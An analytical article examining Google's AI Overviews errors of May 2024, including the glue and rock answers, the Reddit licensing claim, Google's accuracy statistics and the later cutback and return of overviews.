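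The overview wrongly attributed the claim to "UC Berkeley geologists", who are characters in The Onion's article. Everyone who knows the paper understands that, but in Google's summary they looked like real experts vouching for the claim, and The Onion was not named. For a reader who did not open the links, this was worse than no attribution at all.

Google had begun moving from links to assertions long before it used generative models to make them. In January 2016, a scholar writing on the blog of Oxford University Press (2016) asked Google "what religion is Barack Obama?" and got a box with the single large word "Muslim". Underneath, in smaller type, was the Wikipedia passage that the answer supposedly came from, which began, "Though Obama is a practicing Christian". Anyone who read that line could see the contradiction. The 2024 overview about Obama gave only the false sentence, so a reader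 had to find and understand a chapter in an academic book to discover the problem.

Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* describes both features as part of Google's change from a "referrer" to an "omniscient responder". That slightly understates the older Google's role, because people have always treated the top result as something of a recommendation. But a silly page that Google ranked too high used to waste a few seconds of the user's time, and now it can supply the answer.

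### Did the Reddit licence cause the glue answer?

The popular explanation for the glue answer was Google's deal with Reddit. In February 2024, three months before the launch, the companies announced that Google would get direct access to Reddit's posts, and people joked that the posts would poison Google's AI. When the glue answer appeared, 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* said the joke had come true. Digital Trends mentioned the deal and said it was "not hard to connect the dots".

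Even the price is less certain than these articles suggest. MediaPost noted that Google gave no figure for the partnership and credited the reported millions to Reuters. Robison (2024) also used the word "reported" in the headline *Reddit's reported $60 million data deal with Google may be the answer*.

The causal claim conflates three routes by which a Reddit comment could reach an answer. A model may learn from the comment during training. Google may receive it through Reddit's Data API, which delivers posts under license in a structured form. Or Google's crawler may have copied the public web page into the Search index, where the system finds it when someone enters a query.

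Training is the least likely of these. Models memorise some passages word for word, but usually ones that occur many times in their training data, and an old forum reply about pizza is unlikely to be one of them. Google says that AI Overviews are "not simply generating an output based on training data". The word "simply" leaves room for some influence, and nobody outside the company can rule it out. But Google's post of 30 May listed the glue advice among overviews that "featured" content from discussion forums, which sounds like a description of retrieved pages.

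It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the glue comment reached Google through its licensing deal with Reddit. The comment dates from about 2013 and the deal from 2024, but Reddit's announcement, as reported by TipRanks, covered its "vast corpus of existing content" as well as fresh posts. In *An expanded partnership with Reddit*, Google listed both display and training among the permitted uses, and said that it would receive "enhanced signals" to help it understand Reddit's content.

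Google did not need the licence to use the comment, however. The comment had been on a public page for 11 years, and the same announcement says that the partnership "does not change Google's use of publicly available, crawlable content". Reddit had not yet blocked other search engines either. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, found that the site's robots.txt, the file that asks crawlers to stay away from certain pages, had barred all crawlers since about 25 June 2024, a month after the glue answer. He thought the block was probably connected with the Google deal, since Google appeared to receive a different version of the file, but he had no confirmation. The licence may well have become important to Google's access from that summer.

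The timing also counts against Google's deal with Reddit as a simple explanation. Glenn Gabe, a search analyst whose posts Suzuki reproduced on a Japanese blog about search, dated the surge of Reddit and other forums in Google's results to the autumn of 2023, when Google introduced a ranking change intended to bring out "hidden gems". Reddit was already much more prominent by the time the companies announced their deal. Gabe still wondered whether the deal had given Google a "firehose" of Reddit content.

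The answer about eating rocks is the best evidence that Google's contract with Reddit isn't needed to explain this kind of error. That answer came from a joke on ResFrac's site, and nobody has reported that Google pays ResFrac for its web pages. Yet the joke became an answer within days of the launch, just as the one on Reddit did. At most, the contract could have made Reddit's jokes easier to find than those on other sites.

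A weaker version of the claim may still be true. Google wrote in its announcement that people increasingly used its search engine to find advice on Reddit, and that it wanted to make such content easier to reach. A company with that aim may have ranked forum threads favourably, making it more likely that a thread about sliding cheese would reach the model. But this preference was visible in the results before the licence was public, and it could have had the same effect even if Google had never paid Reddit.

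404 Media is more convincing in its broader complaint that the system indiscriminately reassembles whatever people have posted, and that Google is to blame rather than Reddit's jokers. Some Reddit users did discuss ways to feed the AI fake posts after the deal became public in February, according to The Daily Dot. The glue comment was not part of those plans, since it predated any such system by about a decade.

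## How did Google explain the errors, and does the explanation hold?

Google's spokespeople sent reporters short statements in the first few days, and on 30 May Liz Reid, the head of Search, published a longer explanation. Her account of the best-known examples mostly holds up, but her claims about how rarely the system makes errors are harder to judge because Google released almost none of the evidence behind them.

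### The first statements to the press

In the statement that Morris printed on 23 May, Google called the queries uncommon and distinguished two kinds of failure. It would "take action as appropriate" when an overview broke its content policies, and would use overviews that were merely wrong as examples while it refined its systems. "Policy-violating content" overlaps only partly with false content, though a hurried reader could easily take the two to be the same.

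In a statement the next day, which The Independent carried, Google mentioned doctored images and answers it couldn't reproduce in the same sentence, although only the doctored images were evidence of forgery. The Associated Press understood Google's overall position to be that the system was working as it should in most cases.

### Hallucination and "top web results"

Reid wrote that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" the way other products built on language models might, because Google had designed them to show only information that top web results back up. The rock answer supports her claim, since its advice came from a page that the overview linked to, and a chatbot answering without web results would probably never have given it. A figure from 2026 also suggests that models need search results to answer reliably. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, Google's internal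 tests found that Gemini 3, a much later model, hallucinated 28% of the time without Search.

The Obama answer is harder to reconcile with Reid's claim. The system cited a chapter that did not support its sentence, and the sentence was false, so by the usual definition this was a hallucination. Reid's post suggests a different label for such cases, "misinterpreting a nuance of language on the web". That may well be how the mistake happened, but a misreading can still produce an unsupported sentence. If Google classifies every misreading as something else, it will find few hallucinations.

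The answer about eating rocks relied on essentially one page, which Reid described as "one of the only websites that tackled the question". Readers might take "backed up by top web results" to mean that several good pages agree. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, quoted by Pixel Envy, objected that the design rests on the false assumption that Google's ranking favours accurate pages over pages tuned to rank well.

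Edwards is right about the assumption, but his explanation doesn't fit the best-documented errors. The glue tip came from an ordinary forum thread, the rock advice from a real company's website and the Obama citation from a university press. Nobody had manipulated the rankings to promote any of them. According to Popular Science's *Study*, Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told The New York Times in 2026 that the AI features use the "same ranking and safety protections" that block most spam. This later defence has the same weakness, because even a perfect spam filter would have let all three sources through.

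### Did the cats on the moon have a source?

Nobody has published one. The Independent named no page behind the Associated Press's result, and Reid's post doesn't mention it at all.

If the system retrieved a joke about cats in space, this is the same kind of error as the rocks and the glue. The wording is slight evidence that the model made up the answer instead. Neil Armstrong did speak of one small step, and Buzz Aldrin did deploy equipment on the moon, so the answer reads like familiar facts about Apollo 11 with cats inserted. A model generating examples to fit the question's premise might write that, but so might a person making a joke, so the wording isn't conclusive.

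Google could settle whether the model invented the story by checking which pages its system fetched. If none supported the story, the model invented it, and the rule about showing only supported information failed in that case. Reid claimed only that the system "generally" does not make things up, so one invented answer would not disprove her claim. To test it, somebody would need to know how often the system invents answers.

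### What Sundar Pichai had said

Two weeks before Reid's post, Nilay Patel interviewed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for The Verge's podcast Decoder. They spoke the day after the I/O keynote, before the errors had made news. Patel asked when people would be able to trust these products without a warning to check the information. Pichai replied that hallucination was "still an unsolved problem" and in some ways "an inherent feature" of language models, because it also lets them write a poem in somebody's style. When Patel asked whether Google's researchers had a solution planned, Pichai said that measures of factuality were improving from year to year "but it's not solved".

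He had held this view since at least April 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported him as saying, "No one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problems".

Pichai and Reid do not flatly contradict each other, because he was describing language models in general and she was describing a model attached to a search engine. Pichai also told Patel that language models aren't necessarily the best way to get facts right, and that grounding them in Google's search work should give people a better experience. Reid expressed the same idea about grounding more confidently.

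Pichai and Reid differ on how much of the problem remains. Pichai said that Google still showed disclaimers because the models would, by their nature, sometimes get things wrong. Reid wrote that when overviews are wrong, the cause is usually something other than hallucination. If hallucination is inherent to these models, the one that writes the overviews is prone to it too, and retrieval can only make it less frequent. The public evidence fits Pichai's more cautious account better, because it includes at least one answer that its own citation did not support and another that nobody has traced to any page.

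Chirag Shah, the University of Washington search specialist, told O'Brien that even if the system was technically not making things up, it was still retrieving false information and putting it into its summaries. "If anything, this is worse," he said, because people had trusted Google's search for decades. He is right that a reader who gets bad advice does not care which stage produced it, but the distinction is still useful to engineers because inventing false information and retrieving it are faults that need different checks.

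### Three causes of error

Reid said overviews usually go wrong because the system misinterprets the query, misinterprets the language of a web page, or doesn't have much good information available. The list is a good rough guide to the viral answers. There was too little good information about eating rocks. The system misread the pages it used for its answers about Obama and about the presidents' degrees from Wisconsin. A question such as whether a dog has ever owned a hotel could count as a misread query, since the system took a silly premise seriously.

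Google's list of causes also fits the division between retrieval and writing that MIT Technology Review used. Misreading a page is a writing failure, and when good pages are scarce, the system has nothing useful to retrieve.

But the categories are so broad that almost any wrong answer fits one of them, which makes the list hard to disprove. One of the more dangerous answers, about the appendix, does seem to fall outside it. Avram Piltch, who got the answer for Tom's Hardware, had entered a clear query, and the system had a good source but left out its most important sentence, the warning to get immediate medical attention. The puffball advice, which a mycologist called "more or less correct", had a similar fault. Reid's post does not discuss omissions, perhaps because nobody had publicly mocked one.

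Naming a cause doesn't excuse the error. Interpreting queries and finding good pages is a search company's job, as Shah pointed out to O'Brien. Reid wrote, correctly, that other Search features face the same difficulties.

### Data voids

Reid explained the rock answer using the term "data void", which comes from research on search engines. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term and set out the idea with danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft and Data & Society. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines a data void as a search term for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic".

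They began by comparing "basketball" with "underwater basket weaving". Far more people search for and write about basketball, so a search engine has plenty of pages to choose from and past searches to learn from. A random string of letters returns nothing. Problems arise between these extremes, when only a few pages match and the search engine shows them because it has nothing better.

One of their examples was Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with about 500 people. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results, but most of those on the first page were pages that weather, property and directory sites had generated automatically for every town in the country. In February 2018 the researchers found only a handful of Bing searches for the name, probably their own. Anyone who built a website about the town and did a little work on its ranking could have reached the first page. That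 position is valuable because people looked at a second page of results for fewer than 3% of Bing queries.

Golebiewski and boyd were mainly worried about people who exploit such gaps on purpose. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, activists flooded social media with posts linking the town and the gunman to Antifa, the far-left movement. Because hardly anything else about the town existed online, the rumour reached search results and a Newsweek headline within hours. Other gaps last for years. The phrase "black on white crime" appeared almost only on white supremacist websites, and Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015, wrote that searching for it had started his radicalisation. In a third kind of gap, nobody set out to manipulate the results. Image searches for "CEO" returned mostly white men because of who held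 such jobs, how stock photographers labelled their pictures and which pictures people clicked.

The question "How many rocks should I eat?" fits the definition of a data void well, since one satirical article dominated the little material that existed. Most of the original cases involved someone trying to manipulate people. In Data & Society's 2024 essay *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalled that the idea came from watching people build a whole "ecology" of material around new terms to draw the curious in. The rock answer shows that a void can cause trouble even when nobody is trying to manipulate anyone.

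A data void also doesn't explain why Google showed a summary instead of leaving the ordinary links. Golebiewski and boyd argued that removing bad pages doesn't solve the problem, since new ones can replace them, and that somebody has to supply good ones. Nobody was likely to write good pages about eating gravel, but Google had an easier remedy, which was to show no overview. Reid accepted this when she listed nonsensical queries among those that should not get one.

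Like basketball, the cheese question is fairly well covered online, as the sensible tips in the same overview show. Perhaps few pages used the exact words of the query and the Reddit thread matched them best, which may partly explain why the thread came up. But search engines exist partly to find relevant pages that use different words from the query, so a narrow void of this kind would not fully excuse the error.

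Reid attributed the glue to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums" and did not call the cheese question a data void. Her description of the source is fair, but it doesn't explain why the system chose that comment when it had better ones. The Obama question isn't a data void either, since the system found good sources. It does somewhat resemble "black on white crime", because people who write "Muslim president" are usually discussing the conspiracy theory.

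### Were the queries rare or nonsensical?

Many of the queries that produced errors were rare. Reid pointed readers to Google Trends, which measures interest in search terms, to show that "practically no one" had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. She also wrote that Google had seen nonsensical new searches that seemed aimed at producing errors, which is believable, since people on X were openly sharing ways to do this. The rarity of the queries matters to any estimate of harm because a wrong answer can mislead few people if few people ask the question.

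Responding to Google's earlier statements, Casey Newton of Platformer accepted this defence for some queries. He thought Google's testers had probably never asked whether gasoline could go into spaghetti, and that companies release big changes gradually to find such gaps. But he called questions about the race or religion of American presidents, or about cheese that won't stick to pizza, "straightforward uses of Google" that the older search engine had handled well. He added that Google could have launched overviews in a few narrow categories but chose to go broader.

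Pixel Envy found Reid's reasoning "almost circular". Google had been promoting its AI search with requests such as a seven-day plan of microwaveable meals for a student in a dormitory on a tight budget. Pixel Envy looked that request up in Google Trends, as Reid had suggested for the rocks query. The full version produced an error message, and even a shortened version was too rare to have any data, so Google's own promotional example was also an uncommon query by Reid's measure.

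This objection is hard to answer. A written summary is most useful for unusual questions, because no single page is likely to cover all their conditions. Reid said in the same post that people were asking Google longer and more complex questions, which she counted as a success. Longer questions are rarer almost by definition. Google can reasonably say that AI Overviews handle some unusual queries badly and others especially well, but it needs to explain how it tells them apart.

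"Nonsensical" might be that explanation, because the student wants a real meal plan and nobody wants to eat rocks, but the word fits the query less well than it first seems to. "How many rocks should I eat?" is a clear question with a correct answer, which is none. A child might ask it, and so might someone who had just read the Onion article. Google's system only had to give that answer or not respond.

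404 Media's *Behind the Blog* dismissed Reid's post as "damage control" that blamed users and the media for using Google in the wrong way. That is a little unfair. Reid did complain about odd searches and faked images, but she also conceded that inaccurate overviews had appeared and that they showed where Google needed to improve. *Behind the Blog* also said the post was full of "huge claims that are not backed up with any information", which is true of Google's statistics.

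### As accurate as featured snippets?

Reid wrote that in Google's tests, AI Overviews had an accuracy rate "on par" with featured snippets. The comparison is sensible, since no search feature is perfect and people had been using snippets for about a decade. If AI Overviews made no more mistakes than snippets, some of the outrage was a reaction to the feature being new.

Google has kept to this position. When the Guardian questioned a set of health overviews in January 2026, the company replied that their accuracy was "on a par" with other Search features, including snippets, according to Search Engine Journal. Google also said that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots.

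The meaning of "on par" depends on what the testers counted. A snippet often answers one question with one fact, while an overview may contain ten separate statements. If every statement in both features had a hypothetical 99% chance of being right, and mistakes occurred independently, a one-statement snippet would be entirely correct 99% of the time and a ten-statement overview about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power). A tester who counted statements would find the two features equally accurate, but one who counted whole answers would find errors in overviews nearly ten times as often. Reid did not say which method Google used.

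The comparison also depends on which queries Google tested. Snippets work best when one page has a neat answer, and Google intends overviews for questions where no page does. Equal scores would be impressive if Google tested each feature on its own typical queries, but if it used simple queries for both, they would reveal little about the complex queries Reid was advertising. Outsiders can at least compare the two features on the same subject, as *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) did for baby care and pregnancy.

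Someone also has to decide what counts as accurate, which the Decoder interview shows can be difficult. At I/O, Google had demonstrated its search answering a question about a jammed film camera, and the highlighted advice was to open the back. Patel pointed out that this would ruin the film. Pichai said that the team had consulted several subject experts, who all thought the answer acceptable, and he argued that opening the camera makes sense if the pictures aren't valuable. The experts may have judged only whether the advice would free the mechanism. An answer judged that way could pass as accurate and still ruin a user's photographs.

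Patel also said that Google put a notice on its AI answers telling people to check them, and did not necessarily do so for featured snippets. That difference is odd if the company believed the two were equally accurate. Lawyers may have insisted on the notice for a new product, or Google may have thought that errors in newly written text are harder for readers to spot.

### One in 7 million

Reid wrote in her post that Google found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries on which AI Overviews appeared. She defined a violation as information that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative". Taken at face value, this is an excellent record, and it suggests that the filters against the worst material were working and that the company had very few such answers to remove by hand.

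The figure counts policy violations, not all errors. An overview can be false without violating any policy, as the claim that Andrew Jackson graduated in 2005 presumably was. Every overview could contain such a mistake without changing the figure. Even dangerous mistakes may not have counted. According to O'Brien, Google removed the Obama answer because it violated the policies, but addressed the rocks and glue answers through broader improvements to its systems. If that difference reflects how Google classified these answers, it treated advice to eat rocks as a quality problem rather than a policy violation, even though Reid's definition of a violation included the words "potentially harmful". She did not say which category the glue or mushroom answers fell into.

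Reid also counted unique queries, which presumably means that a query counts once however many people enter it. Suppose overviews had appeared on 700 million different queries and people had viewed them 3.5 billion times. At Google's rate of one in 7 million, 100 of those queries would have produced a violation. If only one person entered each of the 100, one viewing in 35 million would have contained a violation. If 100,000 people entered one of them and one person entered each of the other 99, the rate would have been about one in 35,000. Google's statistic would be the same in both cases, although about a thousand times as many people would have seen a violation in the second.

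There is no evidence that the second case is closer to the truth. Popular queries probably get better answers, since more pages cover them and more users can report mistakes. The rate per viewing would then be lower than Google's figure. But a query can also become popular because its answer is bad. Once the rock screenshot had spread, many people must have typed the question to see for themselves, and Google would still have counted it as one unique query.

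The figure is also uncertain because it includes only the violations that Google "found." Reviewers would have to check about 21 million randomly sampled overviews and find no violations to show with 95% confidence that violations occur on fewer than one query in 7 million. Google can hardly have done that by hand in two weeks, so it must have relied on software, user reports or both, and each of these misses some violations. If Google found only one violation in ten, the true rate would be one in 700,000. The text of an overview also changes from one run to the next, so a query could pass when Google checked it and fail when somebody used it.

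### What Google would have to publish

Google could let others check its accuracy claim without revealing how its ranking works. It would have to say how many overviews it tested, when it tested them, and how it chose the queries. A sample weighted by how often people view each overview would show what a typical user gets, and a second sample of only rare queries would test the excuse Google relied on most. Google would also need to publish the scores for both overviews and snippets, since "on par" could mean 99% for both or 80% for both.

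Google would also need to publish its instructions to reviewers. These would show whether reviewers checked an overview against the facts or only against the pages it cited. The difference matters because the answer about eating rocks was false but matched its source. The instructions would also show whether a missing warning counts as an error, and whether one bad sentence makes an otherwise good answer count as wrong. Google should report results for medical questions separately, because an average over all topics could hide a poor score where mistakes do the most damage.

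The size of the test also matters. If snippets were right 95% of the time and overviews 94%, Google would need to check roughly 8,000 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a few hundred of each, the two features could look equally accurate even if one were clearly worse. At Google's scale, a one-point difference would mean many more wrong answers every day.

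No one could repeat the work unless Google kept the text of each overview as it appeared and the pages it cited, because a new search may give a different answer. Rare queries sometimes contain names, illnesses or other private details, so the company can't just post them online, and releasing only common queries would leave out the ones in dispute. Google could let outside auditors examine the full sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish their totals.

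Some outsiders have run their own tests. When one company did so in 2026, Google called the test flawed, saying it did not reflect real-world search behaviour, TechSpot reported. The objection may be sound, but nobody outside Google can fully answer it, because only Google has the records of what people search for.

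## What did Google change, and did AI Overviews appear less often?

Google removed specific answers during the first week of mockery, and on 30 May it announced general changes to the system. Outsiders could not inspect those changes, but several companies that sell search data were already tracking how often overviews appeared and which sites they cited.

### Removing answers one at a time

On 24 May, The Verge's *Google scrambles to manually remove weird AI answers in search* (2024) reported that Google was racing to disable AI Overviews manually for specific searches as memes appeared, which explained why so many answers vanished soon after people posted them. By 27 May, the headline of Android Authority's *Google is playing whack-a-mole with disastrous AI Overviews gone viral* (2024) compared the effort to a game in which a new target pops up as soon as the player hits the last one.

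Blocking a query is fast and reliably stops the summary for that wording, and perhaps for close variants, but it doesn't change the source page, its ranking or the model. Such a block would explain why Avram Piltch could still get the false Obama answer by rewording the query, but so would random variation between runs.

Google made general changes and also removed individual overviews, so it was fair to write in its post that "we don't simply 'fix' queries one by one". It described the general changes as updates that would help with broad sets of queries, including ones it had not seen yet, and the removals as action on the small number of overviews that broke its content policies.

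### The general fixes

Google said it had made "more than a dozen technical improvements" and listed some of them. The listed changes affect different steps in turning a query into a summary.

Better detection of nonsensical queries affects when AI Overviews appear. A good detector probably has to examine the search results as well as the query's wording, because "How many rocks should I eat?" has the same form as "How many eggs should I eat?". Telling them apart requires either information about rocks or evidence that hardly any serious pages answer the question. Google did not say whether its detector uses search results.

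The limit on satire and humour applies later, when the system selects its sources. Google wrote that it had "limited the inclusion" of such content, which is weaker than a ban. The limit also works only on satire that the system recognises, and the copy on ResFrac's site would have been hard to recognise because it was unlabelled.

Google also limited the use of user-generated content, but only in "responses that could offer misleading advice". Under that rule, a Reddit thread could still support an overview about which film to watch, but would count for less in one about medicine. It is hard to predict which subjects will produce bad advice, and before May 2024 few people would have considered cheese sliding off pizza a risky one.

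Google restricted overviews on queries where they "were not proving to be as helpful", but it did not name these queries or explain how it measured helpfulness. An accurate overview can be unhelpful if the search results already answer the question. Google's *How AI Overviews in Search Work*, a draft from June 2024 that became an exhibit in a US antitrust case, said the company had designed overviews for queries where they "add additional benefit beyond what people might already get on Search". Any fall in the number of overviews could therefore mean that Google feared errors or that it judged many summaries redundant.

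Google announced "additional triggering refinements" for health searches, which could mean that fewer of them produced overviews or that different ones did. It said it already aimed not to show overviews for hard news.

None of the fixes Google listed applies to the step where the model writes the text. Google said it had dealt with misread web pages either by improving its algorithms or by removing answers under its policies, but it gave no details of the improvements. The listed fixes would not have stopped the Obama answer unless Google restricted overviews on that subject.

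### What withholding a summary does and does not repair

If Google stops showing an overview for "cheese not sticking to pizza", people who type that query will no longer get the glue tip from Google. They will see links, perhaps including the Reddit thread, where the joke is easier to spot. They will also lose the sensible tips that appeared beside the glue. The restriction does not train the model to recognise the joke, so the model may well repeat the comment if the system fetches the same thread for a question that the restriction misses, such as how to thicken pizza sauce.

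Withholding answers can make a system look more accurate even when the model has not improved. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 1% of 900 ordinary searches and 30% of 100 odd searches wrong. It produces 9 + 30 = 39 wrong answers out of 1,000, an error rate of 3.9%. If Google stops showing overviews for the odd searches, 9 wrong answers remain out of 900, and the error rate falls to 1%.

That is a benefit, because 30 people no longer get a wrong answer, and withholding an answer when appropriate is part of doing the job well. But if Google lifts the restriction without improving the model, the 30 errors will return.

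### The New York Times tries Google's own examples

When Google introduced AI Overviews at I/O, it offered six text queries for the public to try. On Friday 31 May, the day after Google announced its fixes, reporters entered all six again. The New York Times' *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024) reported that only one, a request for science projects to do with a 12-year-old son, still consistently produced an overview. A question about getting a coffee stain out of a carpet now returned a passage from the website of JDog Carpet Cleaning & Floor Care, and one about cleaning a fabric sofa returned a link to HGTV, the home-improvement channel.

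Six queries are a very small sample, and the newspaper warned that results may vary by user and location. But Google had picked these queries to show off the feature, and they were sensible questions. Five of them no longer produced overviews, which suggests that the cutback went well beyond silly questions and dangerous topics. The Lifehacker writer had likewise seen no overviews in about two dozen everyday searches.

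It is less clear why Google withdrew the overviews. The carpet cleaner's advice may have made a summary unnecessary, as the June draft would suggest. Google's spokeswoman Ashley Thompson said overviews were still helping people "on a large number of queries", and the company told the Times it was not pulling back for the long term. Patrick Hall, who teaches decision sciences at George Washington University, thought Google "should have rolled this out more slowly".

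### The fall from 84% to 15%

The most widely repeated figure about the cutback came from BrightEdge, which sells search-marketing software and had tracked Google's AI results since November 2023. In a press release of 4 June, BrightEdge (2024) said Google had gradually reduced AI in search results "from 84% to under 15%". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Shows For Only 15% Queries, Down From 84%* (2024) described the embarrassing answers and Google's update before giving the figures, so a reader could easily conclude that the errors had caused the whole drop.

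The 84% and 15% figures count different things. The 84% comes from the trial of the Search Generative Experience. It includes collapsed summaries, which Google showed in shortened form, and what BrightEdge called opt-in results, where Google offered to write a summary if the user asked for it. By the time of the 15% figure, the feature had launched publicly and opt-in results had almost disappeared. 9to5Google wrote that a drop from 84% to 15% was "not accurate to the situation", but accepted that Google had scaled back considerably.

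The timing is an even bigger problem for the popular story. On 9 May, five days before the launch, BrightEdge (2024) reported that the share of results without an AI summary had risen from 25% to 65% since mid-April, which means the share with one had fallen from 75% to 35%. The whole drop came from opt-in results, and the number of collapsed summaries had not changed. So 49 points of the 69-point fall from 84% to 15% came before the public launch, and the first viral error did not appear until 19 May.

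BrightEdge also changed its explanation. In May it suggested that Google might be stress-testing the system or making room for new formats. In June it said Google was probably trying to reduce the risk of incorrect answers. Both explanations were guesses about Google's motives, though the later one may be right, since Google could have noticed errors during its own test. Search Engine Roundtable added that summaries cost money to run and probably did not work well with Google's advertisements.

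A fairer comparison starts after the launch. Android Authority's *Evidence suggests Google scaled back AI Overview search results* (2024), citing figures BrightEdge gave WIRED, reported overviews on about 27% of tracked queries right after I/O and 11% a few days later. That drop also came before the errors were widely known. The starting figure is uncertain, because 9to5Google, also using BrightEdge's data, reported 40–50% for the first rollout.

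| Date in 2024 | Share of BrightEdge's tracked queries with an AI result |
|---|---|
| Test version, at its height | 84%, including opt-in results |
| 9 May, before the launch | 35% |
| Just after 14 May | about 27% (40–50% in another report) |
| A few days later | about 11% |
| 30 May | under 15% |
| 1 June | 11% |
| 30 June | 7% |

### What changed in June

The fall from 11% to 7% during June is more likely to be an effect of the fixes, because it followed them. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews showing less often, with less Reddit, data shows* reports similar results from two other companies. seoClarity found overviews on 7.6% of 2,700 keywords, compared with 17.4% between 14 and 30 May. This is the most useful comparison, provided that seoClarity used the same keywords both times, because the earlier period runs from the launch to Google's announcement. SE Ranking found overviews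 on 8.71% of 100,000 keywords.

The measured frequency of AI Overviews depends heavily on how each company collects its data. The Tilt reported another dataset in which overviews fell from 0.6% of desktop searches in May to 0.2% in June. Practical Ecommerce noted that Google showed public overviews only to signed-in users in the United States, so a tracker that was not signed in might have missed nearly all of them. The datasets all show a decline but differ on how often overviews appeared.

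In BrightEdge's June figures, Overviews fell from 26% to 13% of education queries and from 26% to 9% of e-commerce queries. In entertainment they fell from about 14% to almost none. Those removed included summaries about golden-age Hollywood stars, for whom Google already displayed panels of facts. Much of this looks more like general cleanup than an effort to find dangerous answers.

Among health queries, overviews disappeared from about 15% of those seeking general wellness advice, such as "how to lose weight", but became roughly 12% more common for symptoms and 10% more common for treatments. If these were the refinements Google had promised, it had not retreated from medicine, and a mistake about the signs of Crohn's disease could do more harm than one about dieting. Health had been the subject with the most overviews at the end of May, when they appeared for 63% of BrightEdge's health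 keywords. That was down from 76% in January, according to Goodwin's *Google AI Overviews visibility drops, only shows for 15% of queries*.

The clearest change was in the sources that AI Overviews cited. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low* reported, using BrightEdge data, that citations of Reddit had fallen by 85.71% in June and those of Quora, a question-and-answer site, by 99.69%. BrightEdge, however, dated the drop to near the end of May, about when Google announced its limit on user-generated content.

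The size of the Reddit drop is uncertain. Based on BrightEdge's chart, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Barely Showing Reddit Or Quora Citations Anymore* (2024) put Reddit in about 4% of overviews before and under 0.05% afterwards, which would be a fall of nearly 99%. BrightEdge's figure of 85.71% may be lower because it starts from 1 June, when most of the drop had already happened. It is also unclear whether BrightEdge counted all Reddit citations or citations per overview. If it counted all of them, the fall in overviews from 11% to 7% of queries would explain only a little of the decline, because citations per overview would still have fallen by about 78%.

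Ordinary fluctuation does not explain a drop that large either. BrightEdge saw citations of individual sites swing by up to 30% from day to day, so its smaller findings, such as a 28% decline for Wikipedia, may not be meaningful. SE Ranking's data also show a decline for Reddit, which was no longer among the ten sites that overviews cited most. This is the best outside confirmation that Google carried out one of its announced fixes. Google seems to have cut Reddit citations more broadly than it announced, since it had mentioned only responses that could mislead.

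### How far to trust BrightEdge

BrightEdge's releases promoted its tracking tool and its guides to AI search. Marketers are more likely to pay for these if they believe that Google's results are changing quickly, so the company had a reason to publicise large swings in either direction. Its numbers could still be right, and seoClarity and SE Ranking found similar levels in June, though both sell competing services.

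Google objected to the method. According to TechIssuesToday, Ashley Thompson said that the findings "do not reflect what we've seen" and that BrightEdge appeared to have mixed people who had joined the "AI Overviews & More" experiment in Search Labs with people who had not. People in the experiment saw overviews on more searches, so a change in the mix could look like a change in how often Google showed overviews.

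Peters reports in *Google's AI results are showing up less frequently, a study found* that BrightEdge's founder, Jim Yu, replied that the company tracked only users who had opted in. If so, the mix of users did not change, and the decline in June is more credible. But the percentages would then describe a group that saw more overviews than the general public, so the figure for ordinary users at the end of June would have been below 7%. A change that Google made only in Search Labs would also have looked like a change for everyone in BrightEdge's data.

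Google could have settled the matter with its own count, but Android Authority reported that it had declined to share one when BrightEdge's earlier figures came out. Thompson said that overviews continued to appear "for a large number of searches", which could be true at either 7% or 27%. She did not claim that they had become more common or stayed level.

### Overviews and Reddit return

The cutback did not last. Semrush (2025), another search-marketing company, tracked more than 10 million keywords and found overviews on 6.49% of them in January 2025, 24.61% in July and 15.69% in November. *Year in Search* (Hordiienko, 2025) reported overviews on 27.46% of the keywords tracked by Serpstat, a rival company, with the biggest jump in March. BrightEdge's figures are hard to reconcile. Android Central's *A year later, research reveals Google's AI Overviews 'reimagined' Search* gave the company's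 figure as roughly 11% of searches in May 2025, but BrightEdge later put the share at 48% in February 2026, up 58% in a year, which implies about 30% in early 2025.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, avoided the problem of choosing keywords by recording the browsing of more than 900 adults who had agreed to install a tracker. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, of which 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew Research Confirms Google AI Overviews Is Eroding Web Ecosystem*. Semrush found 13.14% in the same month. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Pew's share was 8% for searches of one or two words and 53% for those of ten or more. Google had blamed rare queries for the errors, but it was clearly not avoiding long, unusual searches.

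The feature also spread to new kinds of search. Semrush classed 91.3% of the queries with overviews in January 2025 as requests for information, but only 57.1% in October, as more overviews appeared in searches for shopping and for particular websites. Between March and November, overviews grew fastest in food and drink. News and sport lagged, which fits Google's stated caution about recent events.

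Reddit's citations in AI Overviews also recovered. The analytics company Profound found that AI Overviews cited Reddit more than any other site between August 2024 and June 2025, according to Columbia Journalism Review. That total doesn't show when the recovery began, but a site that ranked first is unlikely to have stayed near zero for most of the period. In Pew's data from March 2025, Reddit supplied about 5% of the links in AI summaries, about the same share as in ordinary results, The Decoder reported.

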